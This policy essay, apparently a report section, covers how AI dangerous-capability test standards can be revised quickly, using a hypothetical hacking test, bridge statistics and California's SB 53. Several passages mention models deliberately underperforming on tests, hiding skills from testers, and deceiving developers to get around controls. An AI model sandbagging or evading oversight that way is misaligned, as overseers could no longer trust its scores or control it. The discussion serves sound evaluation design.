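Suppose a draft test specification contains 100 faults. Reviewers could find 80 of them by studying and attacking the draft, while the other 20 appear only in use. With normal effort, reviewers find 90% of the first group in 24 months, and people using the specification find half of the second group in the same period. Suppose also that, within each group, people find a constant share of the remaining faults each month.

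| Process | Found by review | Found in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, normal effort | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| 6 months, normal effort | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| 6 months, four times the effort | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| 24 months, four times the effort | 80 | 10 | 90 |

With these invented numbers, extra effort makes up for most of the lost 18 months, but it does not reveal the faults that appear only in use. In 2012, for example, researchers collected public keys from across the internet and worked out the RSA private keys of about 0.5% of the secure web servers and devices they had scanned. Many of the devices had created their keys with too little randomness. Studying RSA's mathematics would not have revealed how many manufacturers had made that mistake.

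AI tests also have faults of this kind. Reviewers can find an ambiguous scoring rule by reading it or by having two laboratories run the test, but they can't know in advance whether models with low scores will cause little harm after release.

The table also assumes that extra reviewers find different faults. A thousand copies of one model may all miss the same fault, although the two copies working on HAWK reached different conclusions at first. Saarinen has models from different companies check each other, which should reduce that risk.

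#### Failed attacks and secret ones

Failed attacks are also useful if the people who made them report them properly. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which had then been standards for 27 months. The attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

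Anthropic also reported finding no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and none at all on a less structured kind of lattice. The group of outside cryptographers counted this as meaningful evidence that the less structured kind is secure. It asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. The request is sensible because failing to break a system after a year's work is much stronger evidence of its security than failing after an afternoon.

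Ryan (2026) wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that judging the new attack would take "weeks or months". Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Both may be right, since the attack is no threat today but the outside group expects people to improve it.

Other results are much harder to assess. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses "have always existed", so earlier public reviewers had either missed them or not reported them. The companies told the US government but did not name the affected cryptographic methods or publish how they found the weaknesses. Secrecy gives people time to replace vulnerable systems, and two separate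 discoveries are more convincing than one. But outside cryptographers can't yet check the findings or look for the same weaknesses elsewhere.

### Where the comparison with AI tests fails

A cipher stays the same while people attack it, so each failed attempt adds to the evidence about the same object. AES has not changed since NIST adopted it in 2001, which is why Anthropic could build on an attack from 2013. But developers keep replacing the AI models that a safety test has to measure. The 55 months that SIKE survived in the competition would cover ten model generations at the shorter generation length used earlier, or five at the longer one. A test that had held up for that long would mostly have done so against models no longer at the frontier.

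Some parts of a test stay fixed, such as the formula for a confidence interval or the rule that keeps questions used for tuning out of the final score. Researchers can keep attacking those for years. A minimum review period for the tasks and prompts would have to be much shorter.

A cryptographer who breaks a rival's scheme can become well known by publishing the attack, but the people best placed to defeat an AI safety test often work for the company being tested and may gain more by keeping quiet. A standards body could offer outsiders rewards for showing how to beat a test, just as Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE.

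A successful attack on an AI evaluation is also harder to recognise. A recovered key proves an attack works, but a low score on a dangerous-capability test could mean the model lacks the skill or the testers failed to bring it out. Researchers can partly solve this by training a model to hide a skill they know it has, then asking other testers to find it. If the testers can't find it, the test has a fault, though finding it shows only that the test can detect that particular kind of hiding.

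## Process features that keep an evaluation standard current

An AI test needs new tasks every few months, so its maintainers have to check them quickly and keep new scores comparable with old ones. Proposals for organising this work differ mainly on who should write the test, who should pay for it, and how much freedom the writers should have to change it.

### Who should write and pay for each part

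Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies such as ISO to concentrate on "trailing-edge" subjects, which experts already understand well. These bodies would write process and management standards, while consortia and government institutes would write the detailed test specifications, as partners rather than competitors.

Another option is for new organisations to replace the formal bodies altogether. This happened with the internet, where ISO's standards had little success and the IETF's won. But companies have much less reason to agree on a strict safety test than they had to agree on internet standards. Formal bodies can put some pressure on companies, because they have certification schemes and governments already rely on them.

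The split makes sense because duties stay current for years, while hacking tasks go out of date within months. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, have formal links to SC 42, but Roberts and Ziosi describe the links with government institutes as weak. They also don't explain what happens when two partners disagree. If a model passes MLCommons' hacking test and fails the UK institute's, a process standard that requires only "a suitable test" lets the company report the one the model passed.

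A permanent board could decide which test counts. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose one in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, to set and update the standards for auditing AI developers. They think one-off standards do active harm, because outdated requirements pile up and nobody has the authority to declare them obsolete. One model for the board is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance whenever a new accounting question comes up.

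The board would rely mainly on principles, with some rules for minimum requirements. A rule that developers must use a particular method tends to become routine, whereas a principle of transparency lets them use a better method as long as they explain what they did. However, two laboratories following the same principle can again end up with no test in common. Most of the evidence for the board comes from accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where products change more slowly than AI models. Manheim and colleagues also concede that a board would not by itself stop companies from capturing it.

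The Council on Foreign Relations analysis proposes limiting capture by dividing the work: neutral funding would support the specifications, company funding would support shared tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND's experience with classified research could complement the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights. Companies would sign multiyear agreements tying their funding to model access, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

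The analysis doesn't name a source for the neutral money. Tools are also hard to separate from the specification, because their default settings can affect scores. The UK institute found that a limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears. If companies pay for software with a low default limit, they influence the results without changing the specification. The specification therefore has to fix the value of every setting that affects a score.

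### A floor that cannot fall

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review those requirements on a fixed cycle. A review could raise the requirements but could not reduce the public's safety margin. The regulator could add to the five kinds of risk that the law would list, which include hacking and automated AI research, but could not remove any of them.

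A permanent floor would stop companies from weakening the requirements a little at each review. It would also make every increase harder to win, since companies will fight a permanent rule harder than one they can revisit. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation partly allows for this by letting the regulator relax a technical rule when safety research has made it unnecessary. But the whole regime, including the floor, would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

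A bigger difficulty is measuring the safety margin. If a regulator replaces one hacking test with another and changes the passing score, it is not obvious whether the new rule is stricter.

### A hacking test over two model generations

The design below combines these proposals with features of existing standards, such as AILuminate's numbered versions and WHATWG's public record of every edit to HTML. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and its numbers are invented.

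A formal body adopts a standard that sets out the testing process but contains no test tasks. Under this standard, before releasing a frontier model, a developer must test its hacking skills using the current test specification, put as much effort into drawing out those skills as a capable attacker would, and let an outside evaluator repeat the test. If the model scores above a threshold, the developer may release it only to approved users.

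A permanent board maintains the specification. Version 1 has 400 tasks, each of which requires the model to break into a computer set up for the test. The threshold is 60%. The board also keeps some reserve tasks secret.

| Month | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model A scores 50% on version 1 | The developer can release it to everyone |
| 5.5 | Model B scores 82% | The developer limits access, and the board starts a revision |
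| 6.5 | The board issues version 2 provisionally, with 200 new tasks | Outsiders get 60 days to attack it |
| 8.5 | The attack period ends | The board replaces faulty tasks and runs a bridge test |
| 10 | Somebody releases a free tool that makes models better at hacking | The board provisionally changes only the section on tools, creating version 2.1 |
| 10.5 | The board finishes its review | It confirms version 2 and the new threshold |
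| 11 | Model C is ready for testing | The developer uses version 2.1 |

#### What starts a revision

The board has to start a revision when any model scores above 80%. Version 1 can still show that Model B has crossed the 60% line, but with only 72 tasks unsolved, it can't show much about how far later models have passed that line.

A model that deliberately underperforms would never reach 80%, and scoring errors can keep every model below that threshold. So the board also reviews the test every six months, whatever the scores.

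New tools can matter as much as new models. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model so they could carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this. Under the design, the board revises the section on tools if a publicly available tool raises any recent model's score by at least 10 points.

Incidents are harder to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after the US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, it still hadn't settled which ones companies must report. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), defines incidents narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. A break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, would normally count only if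 the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for some AI incidents. The board can define "incident" more broadly than the law does, because an incident under its definition only starts a review and doesn't lead to a fine. For example, the definition could include every test in which a model reaches a computer outside the test environment.

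#### Changes that expire

Version 2 takes effect before anyone outside the board has checked it properly, so until the board confirms it, developers must run both versions, and only the version 1 score determines whether they must limit access. The version 2 score gives officials an early indication of how models perform on the harder tasks.

Version 2 expires if the board hasn't confirmed it within six months. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar rule for emergencies. The government could order a developer to stop a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials had asked a court to extend it.

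Expiry prevents a hasty change from becoming permanent just because nobody reviewed it. It also gives a company that dislikes the new version a reason to stall. FINRA's supervisor has the opposite rule, under which a proposal counts as approved if the agency misses its deadline. Here, that rule would reward a board for avoiding scrutiny. It is better to require the board to vote before the expiry date and publish each member's vote and reasons. If version 2 fails, version 1 and its threshold stay in force, and the board has 30 days to issue another replacement.

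During the attack period, the board publishes 20 of the new tasks and all of the scoring software. Approved outsiders can study the other 180 under a confidentiality agreement. The board pays anyone who finds a way to pass a task without the skill the task is supposed to measure. Manheim and colleagues recommend publishing the confidentiality agreements themselves, so that readers know what auditors are not allowed to reveal.

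Sixty days is much shorter than the 55 months SIKE lasted in NIST's competition. But an AI model needed only about 60 hours to find the attack on HAWK, so reviewers with such models could find many faults in two months. They would still miss faults that appear only when many laboratories use the test.

### Comparing the old and new versions

In a bridge test, the board runs both versions on the same models. Suppose first that version 2 shares no tasks with version 1. If each version has 400 independent tasks and a model passes about half of them, each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points by the formula given earlier. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points.

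The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore extends about 7 points each way. If Model A scored 50% on one version and 44% on the other, the board couldn't rule out that both sets of tasks came from equally difficult material. The real uncertainty may be larger, because several tasks may involve the same software and so not be independent.

#### Shared tasks

Keeping some of the old tasks in a new version of an evaluation makes a model's scores on the two versions easier to compare. The model's result on a shared task counts equally in both scores, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

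| Shared tasks out of 400 | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points |
| 300 | 1.8 points |

This assumes that the board runs each shared task once and uses the result for both versions. Sharing tasks doesn't make it easier to tell whether the new tasks are harder than the ones they replaced. With 200 shared tasks, that comparison uses the 200 replaced tasks and the 200 new ones, and its standard error is 5 points.

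Shared tasks also keep old content in use. By the time Model C arrives, the new half of version 2 is about four and a half months old, but the shared half is at least 11 months old and more likely to have leaked. The board could limit this risk by retiring every task after two versions.

#### Several anchor models

A bridge test on a single model may be misleading, for example if the model's training data included some of the old tasks. The board therefore uses several "anchor" models of different ability. Here are some possible results with 200 shared tasks.

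| Anchor model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older open model | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| Model A | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Model B | 82% | 64% | 18 points |

The difference grows with ability, so the board can't subtract 12 points from every old score. A bridge test on Model A alone would not have shown this.

Adding models reduces the random error less than one might expect, because models often pass and fail the same tasks. With no shared tasks and five models that each passed about half, the standard error of the average difference would be 1.6 points if the models' results were uncorrelated, but 2.7 points if any two models' results on the same task had a correlation of 0.5.

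The board also needs continued access to the anchor models, but developers often withdraw old ones. The process standard could require developers to keep anchor models available to evaluators for two years. That fits the Council on Foreign Relations' idea of making long-term access part of a funding agreement.

#### Moving the threshold

The board can now convert the 60% threshold to version 2. On version 1, 60% is 10 points into the 32-point gap between Model A and Model B. The same fraction of their 26-point gap on version 2 puts the new threshold at 38 + (10/32) × 26, or about 46%.

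If the board set the new threshold at 50%, it would loosen the rule by about 4 points. The press would probably report that the board had tightened it, since developers would now have to limit access at 50% instead of 60%. Without a bridge test, the regulator could unknowingly break the promise never to lower the floor.

The best estimate of the converted threshold is 46%, with a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. To be 95% confident that the new rule was no looser than the old one, the board would have to choose about 42%. But doing this at every revision would keep making the rule stricter even if the risk hadn't changed. Sharing more tasks would reduce this drift. The board could also openly use 46% and accept some risk of loosening the rule.

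Developers may also aim for a score just below the threshold. Manheim and colleagues cite a "law of limits", under which a maximum tends to become a target. Suppose a model would pass 44% of all tasks of this kind. With a standard error of 2.5 points, it has about a 21% chance of scoring below a threshold of 42%. If the developer makes trivial changes and tries three times, with new tasks each time, the chance of scoring below the threshold at least once is about 51%.

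The specification should therefore require developers to report every attempt. For the same reason, Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report a failure even if the company fixes it before release.

### The second generation of models

Version 2.1 differs from version 2 only in allowing the new hacking tool. The board retests Model B, whose score rises from 64% to 75%. Model C then scores 81% with the same tool.

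Eleven of the 17 points between Model B's original 64% and Model C's 81% came from the tool, so Model C itself is only six points better. Anyone can now use the tool with either model. This matters to officials deciding what to do about Model B, which has become more dangerous since its release even though its developer hasn't changed it.

Model C's score also triggers another revision, only half a month after the board confirmed version 2. If an expert needs 20 hours to write and check each task, 200 new tasks take 4,000 hours. Repeating this every 5.5-month generation would occupy about five people full time, not counting review of their work or bridge tests.

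The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposal to require CAISI tests before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Likewise, even a board with good procedures will leave developers with an outdated test if it can't replace its tasks in time.

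### How a law can refer to a changing test

A law can make the test compulsory by requiring a particular edition, the latest edition, an edition that a regulator has approved, or "best practice". SB 53 has a version of each, although it doesn't require any particular hacking test.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it.

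| Reference | Closest example in SB 53 | Certainty for developers | Who answers for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Training threshold of 10^26 operations | High | The legislature |
| Latest edition | The company's own safety framework | High until the text changes | The company |
| Approved text | Federal rules on reporting incidents | High after approval | A state agency |
| "Best practices" | Standards and practices that the framework must discuss | Low | Nobody in particular |

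#### A fixed edition

If the law named version 1 of the hacking test, developers and courts would know exactly what the law required. Elected lawmakers would be responsible for every change, but they would have to amend the law each time the board replaced the test's tasks.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the definitions directly. Removing that power kept the decision with elected legislators but made updates slower.

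Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that California can probably keep its law up to date, since its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree on the change.

#### The latest edition

A law that required "the current version" would remove the delay, but the board could then change everyone's legal duties without approval from any public official. Developers would also face sudden changes. A company that started testing in month 9 would face a new version in month 10, so the law should let it finish under the old one, perhaps for up to 60 days.

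SB 53 does something similar with the companies' own documents. A developer must comply with its published framework, but can change it if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy, and that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve. The objection leaves out the required justification, which critics can challenge, though the requirement doesn't give any official the power to reject the change.

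#### Approval by a regulator

SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services approve federal rules or guidance on incident reporting that are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal text, in which case breaking it counts as breaking California law. The office must withdraw its approval if the text no longer meets the conditions.

This is a good model for a hacking test because an identifiable agency checks each text and is accountable for the decision, but it is slow. The EU took about three months to cite EN 18286 after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, which is more than half the length of the shorter model generation. Requiring approval only for thresholds and scoring rules, as suggested earlier for SAFA, would save time, but the regulator would need the bridge test results to check that the floor hadn't fallen.

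#### Best practice

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't require the company to adopt any of them. Even if a stricter law required adoption, a developer in month 8 could keep using version 1 and argue that there was no consensus on version 2 because it was still provisional. The Attorney General would have to prove what the industry had agreed on by a certain date, and companies could prevent a consensus by refusing to agree.

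The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue.

Supporters of mandatory transparency think lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, and twelve co-writers led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe the dilemma behind SB 53: acting too early can lock in a policy that doesn't work, and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later.

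That was a reasonable argument for a first law, but California's government already wants to go further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report published in November recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. It also calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, though these are only recommendations so far.

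A mixture would probably work best for the hacking test. The law could name a fixed edition of the process standard, require a regulator to approve each threshold, and refer to the latest edition for the tasks.

### What each shortcut puts at risk

| Feature | Delay it removes | Risk to quality | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process standard and test specification | Waiting up to five years for new tasks | The tasks stop matching the duty they support | Public change log and a yearly check by the formal body |
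| Permanent board | Setting up a new committee for each revision | Companies capture the board | Conflict rules and paid public members |
| Automatic reasons to revise | Waiting for the next scheduled review | The board reacts to a chance result | Repeat the test before replacing any tasks |
| Provisional versions | Waiting for the full review before first use | Faulty tasks come into use | Minimum attack period and automatic expiry |
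| Replacing half of the tasks | Rewriting the whole test | Old tasks leak | Retirement after two versions |
| Legal reference to the latest tasks | Waiting for official approval of each task | A private board changes legal duties | Official approval of thresholds and a right of appeal |

The change log records who proposed a change, what objections people raised, how each member voted and how the change affected the anchor models' scores. It can give the number and type of secret tasks without describing them. It should also list faults the board has already fixed, since evaluators may need to correct old results.

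Conflict-of-interest rules can borrow from Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan for private auditors. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The plan would also require auditors to rotate and restrict moves between an auditor and a company it had examined.

A complete ban on links with industry would exclude too many of the people who understand these tests. Of the thirteen people who wrote Ziosi's report, one has since joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, not that the report is biased. The board could let company experts help write tasks but not vote on thresholds.

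Public members need funding as well as seats. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, and suggest crediting academics' contributions to standards the way journals credit citations. Some of their civil society interviewees doubted they would have real influence without full participation, which is a good reason to give funded members a vote. Grants should last longer than one revision, because newcomers need time to learn the procedure and a member who has to ask the board for more money may hesitate to oppose it.

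Finally, suppose the Spanish engineer from the earlier examples finds that a model can pass one of the new tasks by guessing a default password. She reports it, and the board has 14 days to answer. If it rejects her objection, she can appeal to a panel that includes neither board members nor developers, which has another 30 days to decide. Version 2 stays in use during the appeal, because otherwise a company could delay the whole test by disputing one task after another. The board marks the task as disputed, and evaluators report their scores with and without it. On a test of 400 tasks, a single task changes the score by only a quarter of a point.
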